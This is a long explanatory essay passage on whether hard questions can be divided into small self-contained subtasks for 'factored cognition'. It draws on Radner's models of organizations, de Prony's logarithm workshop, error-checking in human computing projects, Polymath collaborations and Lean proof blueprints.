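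In an auction, only the school knows what the plots are worth to it, but the facts in a tree often come from sources that any worker could read. Whoever divides the problem can therefore avoid this difficulty, as an auction can't, by giving both plots to the same worker. This works only if that person knows the plots belong together and the worker can handle everything about them in 15 minutes.

### Adding up 1,024 numbers

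*Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) argues that markets and bureaucracies both process more information than a human mind could by reducing reality to narrow inputs. These inputs are prices in a market and entries on forms in a bureaucracy. Unlike a market, a bureaucracy usually has someone at the top who needs the combined result, as a decomposition tree does.

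The economist Roy Radner studied how long the combining takes. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors of limited capacity, and measured a firm's efficiency by how many it needs and how long it takes to reach a decision. Suppose the task is to add up 1,024 sales figures, and a manager can add one number per round. One manager alone needs 1,024 rounds. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe how Radner's fastest arrangement would divide the work among 32:

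1. Each manager adds up 32 of the figures, which takes 32 rounds.
2. Half of the managers pass their totals to the other half, who add them to their own in one round. Now there are 16 totals.
3. The managers who still have a total repeat this until there is only one, after 8, 4, 2 and 1.

The combining takes five rounds, because 32 is 2 multiplied by itself five times, so the managers finish in 37 rounds. With N figures and P managers, the general formula is

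N/P + log₂ P

More managers speed things up at first, but not for ever:

| Managers | Rounds for own figures | Rounds for combining | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| 256 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 512 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Even with unlimited managers, the work would take at least 11 rounds, because each round of combining can at most halve the number of totals. Radner (1996) calls this the iron law of delay in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*. The minimum delay grows slowly. Doubling the number of figures adds only one round, so a million figures would take about 21.

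More familiar organization charts are slower. If 32 managers each add up 32 figures and all report to one boss, the boss needs another 32 rounds to add their totals, for a total of 64 rounds. A regular pyramid of 31 managers, in which every manager above the bottom has two subordinates, needs 72 rounds, because the 16 managers at the bottom have 64 figures each and each of the four levels above them takes two rounds. In Radner's arrangement, nobody waits for others to finish, because everyone starts with figures of their own, including the person who ends up at the top.

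For factored cognition, it matters more that no manager has to do much. If each worker could add only two numbers, 1,023 workers in ten layers could still add up all 1,024 figures, and more workers in more layers could add up any number. None would need to know what the figures were for. If all thinking were like addition, factored cognition would obviously work.

Addition is so easy to divide because it is associative, which means that (a + b) + c is the same as a + (b + c). The managers can group the figures however they like. Radner's result holds for other associative operations too, such as finding the largest number. It doesn't hold for the median, the middle value in a sorted list. Suppose three managers have these figures:

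| Manager | Figures | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1, 2, 9 | 2 |
| Second | 3, 4, 9 | 4 |
| Third | 5, 6, 7 | 6 |

The median of their three answers is 4, but the median of all nine figures is 5, even though each manager answered correctly and the boss combined the answers in a way that seems natural. A slightly longer message sometimes fixes this kind of problem. When groups differ in size, the boss can't work out the overall average from the group averages alone, but can if each manager also reports how many figures were in the group. No similarly short addition works for medians in general.

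Radner's assumption of associativity therefore amounts to assuming decomposability. It guarantees that a short subanswer contains everything the rest of the calculation needs from a branch. His model is a good guide to how fast people can combine their work once they have found a way to divide it that meets this condition, but it gives no reason to expect that a hard question can be divided that way.

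The model also assumes that all the figures arrive at once. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1996) studied a firm that continually receives new figures. A manager who reads a subordinate's report has less time for fresh data. They write that when conditions change quickly, a manager may prefer today's newspaper to a subordinate's summary of the past five days. In one of their examples, a report is always worth less than a new observation, and a manager working alone makes the best decisions even if other managers would work for nothing.

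Radner concluded from these delays that bringing all the available information to every decision is inefficient in a large organization, so different people end up making different decisions from different information. (Important information can also get lost between levels.) The organization then faces Hayek's question again of how much each person needs to know about the rest.

### Specialists and unusual problems

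Radner's managers are interchangeable, like the copies in Ought's thought experiment, but most organizations employ specialists. The economists Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont included specialization in a model of the firm in 1994. In their model, absorbing information takes time, and people who repeatedly handle the same type of information get faster at it. But the more finely they specialize, the more time they spend reading one another's reports.

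Suppose a firm has four reports to read, each about a different product. A generalist needs 10 minutes for each, or 40 in total. Four specialists need 6 minutes each, or 24 in total, but one of them must then read summaries from the other three. The specialists save labour if each summary takes less than about 5 minutes to read. If each takes 8 minutes, the firm would do better with one generalist.

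Workers who each get 15 minutes have no time to specialize in this way. Copies could arrive with different training, but then somebody would have to know beforehand which specialists the problem needs.

Managers also spend time keeping their subordinates from duplicating work. *Coordination and delay in hierarchies* (Patacconi, 2009) gives conditions under which higher-level managers spend more time on this and have fewer direct subordinates. But in Ought's thought experiment, the person at the top has as many helpers as anyone else and nine seconds to spend on each.

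Luis Garicano explained hierarchies in 2000 as a way to reduce how much people need to learn. It would take a lot of effort for everyone to learn to solve every problem, and it is often hard to tell in advance who can solve a given one. So the workers at the bottom learn to solve the most common problems, try whatever comes in, and pass on only what they can't solve. If 1,000 problems arrive and the bottom layer can solve 80% of them, it passes on 200. If the next layer can solve three-quarters of those, only 50 reach the experts at the top, who can spend all their time on rare problems. In Garicano's model, when communication gets easier, the lower layers learn less and ask more often.

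Escalation makes efficient use of people who know different things by passing a hard problem up whole until it reaches someone who knows more. A decomposition tree does nearly the opposite, splitting the problem and passing the pieces down to workers who know no more than the person who asked. Organizations that handle hard cases by escalating them are therefore poor evidence that people could solve those cases by splitting them.

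Garicano's arrangement also relies on workers to notice when a problem is beyond them. The staff at Oak Ridge didn't ask anyone about the green solution, because it looked like an ordinary chemical they knew how to store.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

Radner's model assumes that managers add without error. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how an organization's structure affects the mistakes that get through when people do err. They compared a hierarchy, in which a project needs everyone's approval, with a polyarchy, in which any one person can approve a project, even if another has rejected it.

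Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. If two reviewers must both approve a project, 64% of good projects (0.8²) and 9% of bad ones (0.3²) pass. If one approval out of two is enough, a project fails only when both reviewers reject it, so 96% of good projects (1 − 0.2²) and 51% of bad ones (1 − 0.7²) pass.

Which structure is better depends on what comes in. This table shows the average result for 100 projects if every good project that passes gains 1 and every bad one loses 1. It includes a committee of three that decides by majority:

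| Rule | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | 20 good, 80 bad | 50 good, 50 bad | 80 good, 20 bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | −8.0 | 25.0 | 58.0 |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 5.6 | 27.5 | 49.4 |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | −21.6 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% | 0.6 | 34.0 | 67.4 |

Requiring both approvals works best when most projects are bad. The three-member committee judges both good and bad projects better than a single reviewer does, but it needs more reviews. For 100 projects, half of them good, the committee needs about 237 reviews if the third member reads only the projects on which the first two disagree. Requiring two approvals takes 155 reviews if the second reviewer reads only what the first accepted. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses this trade-off between better decisions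 and the cost of more reviews.

Requiring many approvals eliminates many good projects when a rejection is final. If a project has to pass five such reviewers in a row, only 33% of good projects get through. In a decomposition tree, though, another worker could retry the subquestion after a rejection. Suppose half of all attempts are right and reviewers are as accurate as before. With one reviewer, 73% of accepted subanswers are right, and getting one accepted takes 1.8 attempts on average. With two required approvals, 88% are right after an average of 2.7 attempts, and with three, 95% after 3.7. This favours strict checking wherever new attempts take little effort.

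These figures assume that the checkers make mistakes independently. If two copies of the same model always reach the same verdict, a second approval adds nothing. The mistakes of real copies are probably partly correlated.

Rearranging the work can reduce errors even without extra checks. Schulte and Grüner had Radner's managers find the best of many options by comparing two at a time, with some chance of picking the worse one. Suppose there are 16 options and each comparison is right 90% of the time. A manager who works through the list alone, keeping the winner each time, makes 15 comparisons. If the best option comes early, it may have to win nearly all of them. Averaged over its possible places in the list, its chance of being chosen is 46%. If eight managers instead compare two options each, and the winners are then compared in pairs until one is left, the best option has to win only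 four comparisons. Its chance rises to 66% (0.9⁴), although the total number of comparisons is still 15.

Schulte and Grüner found that Radner's arrangement is faster than the two regular hierarchies they studied and more likely to choose the best option. This is encouraging for factored cognition, because here division improves the answer itself. The finding applies to problems in which one option's value doesn't depend on the others. If the town could combine parts of several bus plans, comparing whole plans in pairs would miss the best combination.

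### Teams with one goal

People who study AI sometimes suggest that workers with a shared goal would avoid most of the inefficiency of human organizations. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner define a team as a group whose members all want the same result but observe different facts and control different actions. They analyze what each member should observe, what members should tell one another, and which decision rule each should follow, given that observing and communicating use up resources.

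Suppose two road crews, A and B, share a crane. Each morning, each crew has either an urgent job or a routine one, with equal probability. The crane is worth 10 to an urgent job and 4 to a routine one. If both crews send for it, they block each other and gain nothing. Each crew knows only about its own job.

Without communication, the crews do best by giving the crane to the same crew every day, which gains 7 on average. If each crew instead sends for the crane only when its job is urgent, the average gain is 5, because on some days both crews send for it and on others neither does. So even a completely unselfish team does best by ignoring part of what its members know, although on one day in four this means the crane does a routine job for crew A while crew B has an urgent one.

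A single yes-or-no message can fix this. Every morning crew A reports whether its job is urgent. If it is, A takes the crane, and if not, B does. The average gain rises to 8.5, the same as if both crews knew everything. But if sending the message reduces the gain by more than 1.5, perhaps because someone has to drive across town, the crews do better not to send it and to accept the occasional mistake. The crews share a goal, so they have no reason to argue about whose job is urgent, but communicating still takes time and effort.

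The same holds for auctions. Nisan and Segal describe paying each bidder an amount equal to what all the others gain. Selfish bidders would then become a team in Marschak and Radner's sense, and nobody would have a reason to lie. But finding the best way to divide 20 items could still require a price for each of more than a million bundles.

Somebody also has to design the team. The crane problem has only 16 possible pairs of rules for silent crews, so trying them all is easy. If each crew observed ten yes-or-no facts instead of one, it would face 1,024 possible situations and have 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with over 300 digits. Radner wrote in 1996 that research on teams had progressed slowly because even simple problems quickly became too hard for the person designing the team, and he thought the problems of real firms must be much worse. HCH has no outside designer, so its workers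 would have to come up with their own rules for what to pass on.

Radner's deeper worry was that such theories deal with people who don't know certain facts, but decision-makers are often just as uncertain about what follows from facts they do know. His example was AT&T's management, which could know a great deal about its industry and its own abilities and still not know what strategy to follow for the next five years. He knew of no generally accepted theory of how to be rational about such questions.

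Prices and team messages bring facts to people who lack them. That would have helped the staff at Oak Ridge, who needed something physicists elsewhere already knew. It helps much less with supersymmetry, where every worker in the tree can look up the physics in textbooks and the hard part is working out what follows from it. Many of the questions people would like to give to a decomposition tree are like the supersymmetry case.

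## Dividing and checking routine calculation

Making a table of logarithms also means working out what follows from known facts, because every entry follows from the definition of a logarithm. Here people did divide the work into very small steps, and most of the workers only had to add and subtract. This division of labor is probably the strongest success that supporters of factored cognition can cite.

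### Logarithms made like pins

Astronomers and surveyors used logarithms to replace multiplication with addition. In the 1790s France needed new trigonometric tables, because its metric reform divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the national land survey, got the job, and soon saw that with the old methods he wouldn't live to finish it. In 1824, de Prony, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, recalled how he had opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookshop at the passage about pin making. He decided to manufacture logarithms the same way, with three groups of workers:

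- Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas and calculated some fundamental numbers.
- Seven or eight experienced calculators used the formulas to fill in the top line of each sheet.
- Seventy or eighty people, called computers, filled in the other 99 lines by adding and subtracting.

The computers each did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, and nearly all of them had no idea of the theory behind their work. De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the people with the most limited intelligence, but he gave no figures. His observation resembles the result of the contest at Oak Ridge between physicists and untrained operators.

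He probably exaggerated the size of the workshop. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, used the survey's pay lists to estimate that there were never more than 20 or 25 computers. The workload supports this estimate. The workshop had to produce about 400,000 results, each twice. At 100 correct results per person per day, 16 people could have done this in 500 working days, and the work lasted from 1793 to about the middle of 1796.

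Nearly all the computers in the workshop did the same job on different sheets, much like the copies in Ought's thought experiment. Roegel points out that the workshop wasn't much like a pin factory, where each worker performs a different step.

### Turning a formula into addition

The computers used the method of differences. It is easiest to see with a simple formula, x² + x + 41:

| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
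| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |

The first difference is how much the value rises from one line to the next, and the second difference is how much the first difference rises. The first difference is always 2x + 2, so the second is always 2. Someone who receives only the top line (41, 2, 2) can therefore continue the table forever without squaring anything or knowing that there is a formula. For the next line, they add the first difference to the value, which gives 43, and the second difference to the first, which gives 4.

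No column of differences between logarithms stays exactly constant, but with enough columns, the last one changes so little over a short stretch that the computers could treat it as constant. For example, the logarithms of 100, 101, 102 and 103 rise by 0.00432, 0.00428 and 0.00424, so the steps shrink by nearly the same amount each time. The calculators supplied a new top line before the error from this approximation grew too large. For the logarithms of the numbers from 10,000 to 200,000, they supplied one every 200 numbers, so 950 of their lines were enough for 190,000 logarithms.

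If the second difference in the top line is wrong by one unit, the value 200 lines later is wrong by 19,900 units (200 × 199 / 2). The differences therefore needed more decimal places than the logarithms themselves, and someone who understood the method had to work out how many.

This is about as self-contained as a subtask can be. Each line contains everything needed to calculate the next, so a new person could have taken over at any point without asking questions.

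### Paying only for the skill a step needs

The mathematician Charles Babbage described de Prony's workshop in his 1832 book on machinery and manufactures. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his conclusion that dividing the work lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each step requires. A workman who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles shouldn't spend part of the day turning a wheel, which someone else will do for sixpence, and an accomplished mathematician shouldn't spend the day adding for the same reason.

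Dividing the work apparently saved de Prony little in wages. The pay lists that Roegel reproduces for the autumn of 1794 put several of the computers in the same pay class as the mathematician Charles Haros. More importantly, the division of labor let a handful of mathematicians, who were hard to find at any wage, direct far more calculation than they could have done themselves.

Babbage also wanted to replace the human computers with a machine. His difference engine would have added columns of differences just as they did. He never finished it, but according to Communications of the ACM, the London Science Museum completed a working one in 1991. So the computers' part of the work required no human judgement, at least once someone had settled every detail of the procedure.

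### Red and black pencils

The largest project of this kind was the Mathematical Tables Project, a relief programme for the unemployed that began in New York in 1938. By 1940 it had several hundred human computers. Grier (1998), in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration*, contrasts it with most earlier computing offices, which employed well-educated assistants who could work independently.

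Many of the New York workers knew less arithmetic than de Prony's computers. According to Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005), some did not grasp negative numbers and most did not understand division. The people in charge included mathematicians with advanced degrees who couldn't find other jobs because they were women, Jewish, black or disabled. One of them, Gertrude Blanch, led the committee that turned each problem into worksheets. NIST's *Prehistory* reports that most people only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by one-digit numbers, and only one or two divided.

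The planners avoided the difficulty with negative numbers by having people write positive numbers in black and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall said that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red, so someone adding −3 and −4 saw a red 3 and a red 4 and wrote a red 7. Anyone who had to add a black number to a red one was to "hand the sheets to Group 2".

Unlike the staff at Oak Ridge, the computers didn't have to judge whether a problem was beyond them, because they could tell from the colours. But this worked only because the planners knew in advance every kind of sum that could come up.

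The project's leaders kept the few adding machines for themselves, to calculate starting values and check results. Grier counts 28 published volumes of the project's tables, and NIST counts 37. NIST also says the results were consistently of high quality but gives no error counts, so it is hard to say how much better the project did than other table makers. The project later did calculations for the Manhattan Project, and its workers didn't know what the calculations were for, as was also true of one of the computing groups at Los Alamos.

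### Finding the mistakes

Anyone who employs hundreds of people to add has to expect mistakes. In a table built from differences, one mistake can make every later value wrong. Suppose someone continuing the table for x² + x + 41 writes 7 instead of 6 as the first difference at x = 2. The next three values will be 54, 63 and 74 instead of 53, 61 and 71, and the value at x = 10 will be 159 instead of 151.

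This makes the mistake easy to catch. An expert can calculate the value at x = 10 directly from the formula and compare. In de Prony's workshop, the last line of each stretch had to agree closely with the next line calculated by an expert, so each expert calculation tested 200 lines.

A slip in copying out the finished table is different, because it changes one entry and leaves the others correct. Suppose that a copyist writes 54 instead of 53. Someone can find this by taking the differences of the finished column:

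| | Values | Second differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 41, 43, 47, 53, 61, 71, 83 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| With one slip | 41, 43, 47, 54, 61, 71, 83 | 2, 3, 0, 3, 2 |

The second differences should all be 2, so the sequence 3, 0, 3 stands out, and it is centred on the incorrect entry. The person checking doesn't need to know the correct value.

Each kind of check has its own gap:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
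| --- | --- | --- |
| A second person repeats the calculation | One person's slip | A wrong top line given to both |
| Compare the last line with the next expert line | A slip that carries through to the end | Two slips that cancel out |
| Take differences of the finished column | A single wrong entry | A column that starts at 42 instead of 41 and is too high by 1 throughout |
| Compare with another table | A wrong formula | An error that both tables took from an older one |

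Two errors did cancel out at least once. Roegel found a note in one of de Prony's manuscripts warning that the computers had checked their work only every five or ten lines, or even less often. According to the note, someone correcting the printer's proofs had found such a case in the table of sines.

De Prony was so worried about copying errors that when a minister asked for a pocket edition, he had his computers calculate it afresh. They produced it in nine days, in duplicate. He thought that extracting it from the large tables would have taken months. (Roegel thinks they probably took the starting values from the large tables.)

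Comparing tables was of limited use for finding errors, because almost every large table of logarithms printed between the 1630s and the early twentieth century relied on the work of Henry Briggs and Adriaan Vlacq. De Prony's tables were a rare exception. Pierre Lefort used them in 1858 to look for errors in Vlacq's, and concluded that the logarithm of 26,188 should end in 3 instead of 2 at the tenth decimal. But Vlacq was right, because the digits after the tenth decimal are 49959, so the value rounds down. De Prony's table has 5014 there, which rounds up.

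Readers don't reliably find errors either. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, some wrong figures in the Royal Observatory's copy of a 1781 book of tables were not marked until 1917. It isn't clear how often anyone had used the book before then.

### When both computers are wrong

De Prony had everything calculated twice. If two people each fill in the same 10,000 entries and independently get 1% of them wrong, each will make 100 errors, but they will both be wrong on only about one entry (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01). Even that one will be noticed unless they both wrote the same wrong number. Someone who compares the two columns will find about 198 disagreements and has to recalculate only those.

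If a tenth of each person's errors are shared, perhaps because both misread the same badly written digit, about ten entries will be wrong in the same way in both columns, and comparing the columns won't reveal them. Adding a third person who works from the same page doesn't help. If everyone becomes twice as careful but still shares a tenth of their errors, five wrong entries will go unnoticed. Giving each person a separately prepared starting line could remove far more of these shared errors.

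De Prony's tables contain errors of this kind. At the top of one page in the table of sines, both manuscripts have a 4 instead of a 9. Roegel thinks someone copied the line wrongly for the first calculation, and the second calculation reused it. Both computers could then add perfectly and agree on wrong results. The error was only two units in the 22nd decimal place, but comparing the last line with the next expert value should have exposed it.

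In another table, a computer added 3,525 to 858,338 and got 862,863, which is 1,000 too much. Someone noticed and corrected the lines up to the end of a page, but the next page still started from the wrong figure. The corresponding page in the other manuscript started from the same wrong figure, although its computer had done the sum correctly, so the two calculations weren't independent at that point. The error continued for twelve pages, until the next expert line.

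In 1875 the mathematician Edward Sang argued that the computers must have exchanged sheets and corrected them to match. Sang had never seen the tables, and Roegel doubts the charge, partly because the calculators who supervised the work would probably have noticed. Roegel also takes the close agreement between the manuscripts as a sign of good checking, but it isn't strong evidence against Sang because copying would produce it too.

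Separating people physically makes copying harder. The human computers of Britain's *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of tables for sailors, worked by hand in different places, according to History of Information's *Computing the "Nautical Almanac", Called the "Seaman's Bible"*. But distance doesn't help if everyone receives the same wrong instructions, and even people who work separately can make the same mistake. Roegel quotes an 1834 writer who reported that de Prony had often received the same wrong number from three or more computers working independently.

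### What the mathematicians had already done

The computers did not need to understand the problem because other people had already solved it. One formula covered every logarithm in the table, so a longer table required many more additions but little more mathematics. The formula for the differences came from an article Joseph-Louis Lagrange published in 1772, about twenty years before the workshop opened. The experts could also check a long stretch of work with one calculation.

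Roegel found two ways of rounding in the manuscripts, with no clear rule for choosing between them, and thinks the calculators or computers may sometimes have decided for themselves. Suppose someone starts a column of whole numbers at 10 and adds 0.4 on each of ten lines. Rounding 0.4 to 0 each time gives 10, while keeping the decimals on the side and rounding only the written figures gives 14. In one of Roegel's reconstructed examples, rounding at once leads to an error of 60 units in the 14th decimal place, more than the 50 allowed by de Prony's aim of 12 correct decimals. This seemingly clerical choice could therefore affect whether the tables met their target, and a computer who knew only how to add had no way of telling.

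Finding the detour in the bus example is more like the mathematicians' work than the computers', and no formula gives the cost of the best possible route to check it against. In a decomposition tree, workers with 15 minutes each would have to do this kind of work too. De Prony gave it to a few of the best mathematicians in France, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, and never tried to divide it into such small pieces.

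## Dividing a mathematical proof

De Prony never tried to divide his mathematicians' own work, but in January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed something close to that. He asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a hard problem together by posting small ideas in public. In a passage Nielsen quotes in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Gowers asked about problems that don't naturally split into many subtasks, and set aside those that obviously suit a crowd, such as the search for large prime numbers. Ideally, he wrote, no participant would have to think very hard.

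### A theorem in blog comments

Participants in the first project, Polymath1, looked for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. A simple version of this theorem is about strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. Take a pattern with two blanks, such as 1?3?, and fill both blanks with 1, then 2, then 3. The results (1131, 1232 and 1333) form a line. According to the theorem, anyone who picks a fixed share of all the strings, even 1%, must pick a complete line if the strings are long enough. Furstenberg and Katznelson had already proved this with difficult methods from another field, so the participants knew the theorem was true and only had to find a more elementary proof.

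*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects accounts by people who took part in or followed that project. It says that Gowers declared victory in the first Polymath project after six weeks, and that writing up the proof took closer to six months. Gowers and Nielsen counted about 800 mathematical comments by 27 people in the first project, or about 30 each.

In *The polymath project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, although nearly everyone contributed something influential. They also found that leadership mattered a lot. Emmanuel Kowalski, who joined a later project, thought it was closer to an ordinary collaboration, except that anyone could join at any time.

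Polymath1 shows that people can share original reasoning, but its participants didn't work on self-contained pieces. Everyone could read every comment, and someone who joined late had a lot to read. In *Update on the polymath project*, Nielsen compared this with an online chess game in which a large team chose each move together. Newcomers could join that game easily, partly because only the current position matters in chess. A mathematical discussion has no equivalent of that position unless somebody writes a good summary.

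Several later projects stalled. Polymath4 looked for a faster way to find prime numbers without relying on chance, but got only a modest partial result. Polymath7, on a question about how heat spreads in a triangle, started well but then ran into obstacles. Participants lost interest as they ran out of ideas. Mathematicians working alone also fail to solve hard problems, and nobody compared the two approaches, so these failures don't show that a crowd is worse than one mathematician.

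### A record that fell in steps

Polymath8 was much easier to divide. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 70,000,000 apart. His argument used sets of k numbers, such as 0, 2 and 6 for k = 3. If k is large enough and you add a number n to each member of a suitable set, at least two of the results are prime for infinitely many n. The two primes can't be further apart than the width of the set. (The set 0, 2, 4 isn't suitable, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3.) Zhang needed k = 3,500,000, so a smaller k or a narrower set would improve his result.

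The participants formed five groups, which Terence Tao, who led the project, compared to a production line. Three groups improved the estimates of how evenly the primes are spread. A fourth turned each better estimate into a smaller k, and the fifth looked for the narrowest suitable set of k numbers. For several weeks the record improved almost daily:

| Stage | k | Maximum gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
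| Zhang's proof | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| After improving a function in the fourth group's step | 34,429 | about 390,000 |
| After using a preprint by Janos Pintz | 26,024 | about 280,000 |
| End of the first phase | 632 | 4,680 |

The fifth group needed to know only k, so its task is one of the best examples of a self-contained subtask in research. Andrew Sutherland joined the group although Zhang's techniques were well outside his main area. A computer could check each set he proposed. Another member, Wouter Castryck, admitted that he hadn't grasped every detail of the rest of the proof and felt somewhat uncomfortable about that as a coauthor.

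The final paper had 163 pages, and Tao noted that nobody had to absorb all of it at once during the research. But Tao had read Zhang's whole paper and written explanations of its parts for the others, and Sutherland credited the project's success partly to a leader who could see the whole picture. Kowalski then checked the entire text line by line and recalculated every number. He found one minor mistake, and the journal's referees found a few more. Kowalski thought a similar paper without Tao's guidance could have serious errors if its authors worked separately and none of them fully mastered every part.

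The work also took longer than Tao expected. He joined because ten minutes of effort might give him the world record for a while, but the first phase took several months of his time.

As the group was finishing its paper, James Maynard announced that he had lowered the gap to 600. He had worked alone, returning to an idea from several months earlier, and his proof didn't need the estimates that three of the five groups had worked on. In *Bounded gaps between primes*, Green (2014) calls the new proof much simpler. Tao had independently begun to reach similar conclusions.

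This looks a lot like Marengo and Dosi's simulations, in which separate workers improve quickly but miss a better combination that requires changing several parts together. The production line reduced the gap that the existing argument could prove by a factor of more than 10,000, but only experts who knew the subject broadly saw that much of the argument was unnecessary. A second phase of the project then used the new method to lower the gap from 600 to 246.

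### A proof of ten thousand pages

Gowers mentioned the classification of finite simple groups as a problem that does suit a large collaboration. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry, and finite simple groups combine to form all finite groups, roughly as primes multiply to form whole numbers. The theorem lists every finite simple group, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. More than 100 mathematicians contributed to the proof, which fills over 10,000 pages in several hundred papers, most of them published from the 1950s to the early 1980s.

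Mathematicians divided the classification of finite simple groups by cases. A paper would prove that any finite simple group with a certain property is on the list of known ones, and other mathematicians could then use this result without reading its proof. Daniel Gorenstein drew up a plan in 1972, kept track of the remaining cases and announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete.

He was wrong about one case, the quasithin groups. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on them but never finished it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled the case in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. A proof by cases is a conjunctive task, so one missing case leaves the theorem unproved even if every published paper is correct. Checking those papers would not have revealed the problem, which was in the integrator's record of which parts were finished.

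Few living experts know the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and some of them have been writing a shorter version since the 1990s. The classification is therefore evidence that people can divide a proof that hardly any of them know in full. But the contributors were specialists who spent years on their cases, so it isn't evidence that people can do this in minutes.

### Blueprints and proof checkers

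Someone who formalizes a proof translates it into a language that a computer can check. Lean, the program most of these projects use, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Many people can work on one proof if they first have a blueprint, which a volunteer project typically uses like this:

1. Someone who understands the proof writes it out as definitions and small statements, and notes which earlier statements each one uses.
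2. A program draws these as a graph and marks which ones still need a formal proof.
3. A volunteer claims a statement and writes a proof of it, using the earlier statements.
4. Lean accepts or rejects the proof. When it has accepted all of them, the main theorem is proved.

Suppose the goal is to show that if n² is even, then n is even too. The blueprint defines an even number as 2k and an odd one as 2k + 1, where k is a whole number. It then lists three small statements:

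- Every whole number is even or odd.
- No number is both.
- The square of an odd number is odd.

One volunteer can prove the last statement by working out that (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, without knowing what the statement is for. Another can derive the theorem from the three statements before anyone has proved them, by reasoning that if n were odd, n² would be odd and so couldn't be even.

This is very close to a decomposition tree. Each subtask has an exact description, and you can check its answer without knowing the rest of the proof. But citing a result is harder than in an ordinary paper. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* mentions an 18-page paper that could cite a deep theorem, while the Lean version had to prove it from first principles.

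Three projects show how people have used this method:

| Project | What people formalized | Time | People | Who planned it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment | A recent theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze | December 2020 to July 2022 | About a dozen | Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot, from Scholze's written proof |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa | A proof from the same month about sets whose sums overlap a lot | Three weeks in late 2023 | About 25 | Tao, one of the proof's four authors |
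| Equational Theories Project | Answers to 22 million yes-or-no questions | September 2024 to April 2025 | Over 50 | Organizers, without a complete blueprint |

The Liquid Tensor Experiment provides the most encouraging evidence for factored cognition. Scholze said he had struggled to keep all the objects in the proof in his head. Commelin told him that while formalizing the hardest part, he could see only one or two steps ahead and relied on Lean to track what he still had to prove. So an expert could check the argument while seeing only a small part of it at a time. But Scholze had already found the argument and was available to answer questions.

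The Equational Theories Project sought new results about which laws for an operation ◇ imply which others. For example, x ◇ y = y ◇ x does not imply (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z), as rock, paper, scissors shows. If x ◇ y is the winner of x and y, then x ◇ y = y ◇ x, but (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock.

The 4,694 laws gave 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody could write a blueprint for the whole project in advance because nobody knew the proofs. Organizers posted tasks, software ensured that only one person claimed each task at a time, and Lean checked the results. In the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project, Tao had kept track by hand of who had claimed each task.

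The problem came split into millions of separate questions, but most of the progress came from ideas that settled many questions together, often with the help of automatic theorem provers. For example, if law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. With such shortcuts, fewer than 600,000 answers needed a direct proof in Lean. But about two dozen questions each needed a delicate construction of their own. The hardest took several people several months and over 4,000 lines of code. The organizers had also chosen the problem because it suited a crowd.

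### The wrong statement, correctly proved

A proof checker can't check whether a definition matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to formalize the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of different primes at most 2 apart, and forgets to write "different". Then 5 and 5 count as a pair, as do 7 and 7. This statement is easy to prove, and Lean will accept the proof, although the real conjecture is still open. A volunteer who received the statement as a self-contained subtask might prove it without noticing the mistake.

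Someone who knows the intended theorem has to read the final statement and every definition it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. A mistake in an intermediate statement is less dangerous, because the proof of the main theorem will probably fail if that statement is false or too weak.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems have taken over much of the volunteers' work. In September 2025, the company Math, Inc. reported that its AI agent Gauss had formalized the strong prime number theorem in three weeks, working from an outline written by mathematicians. Tao and Alex Kontorovich had proposed the project in early 2024. In 2026, AI systems also began to find new proofs, and mathematicians and software have checked some of these much more thoroughly than others.

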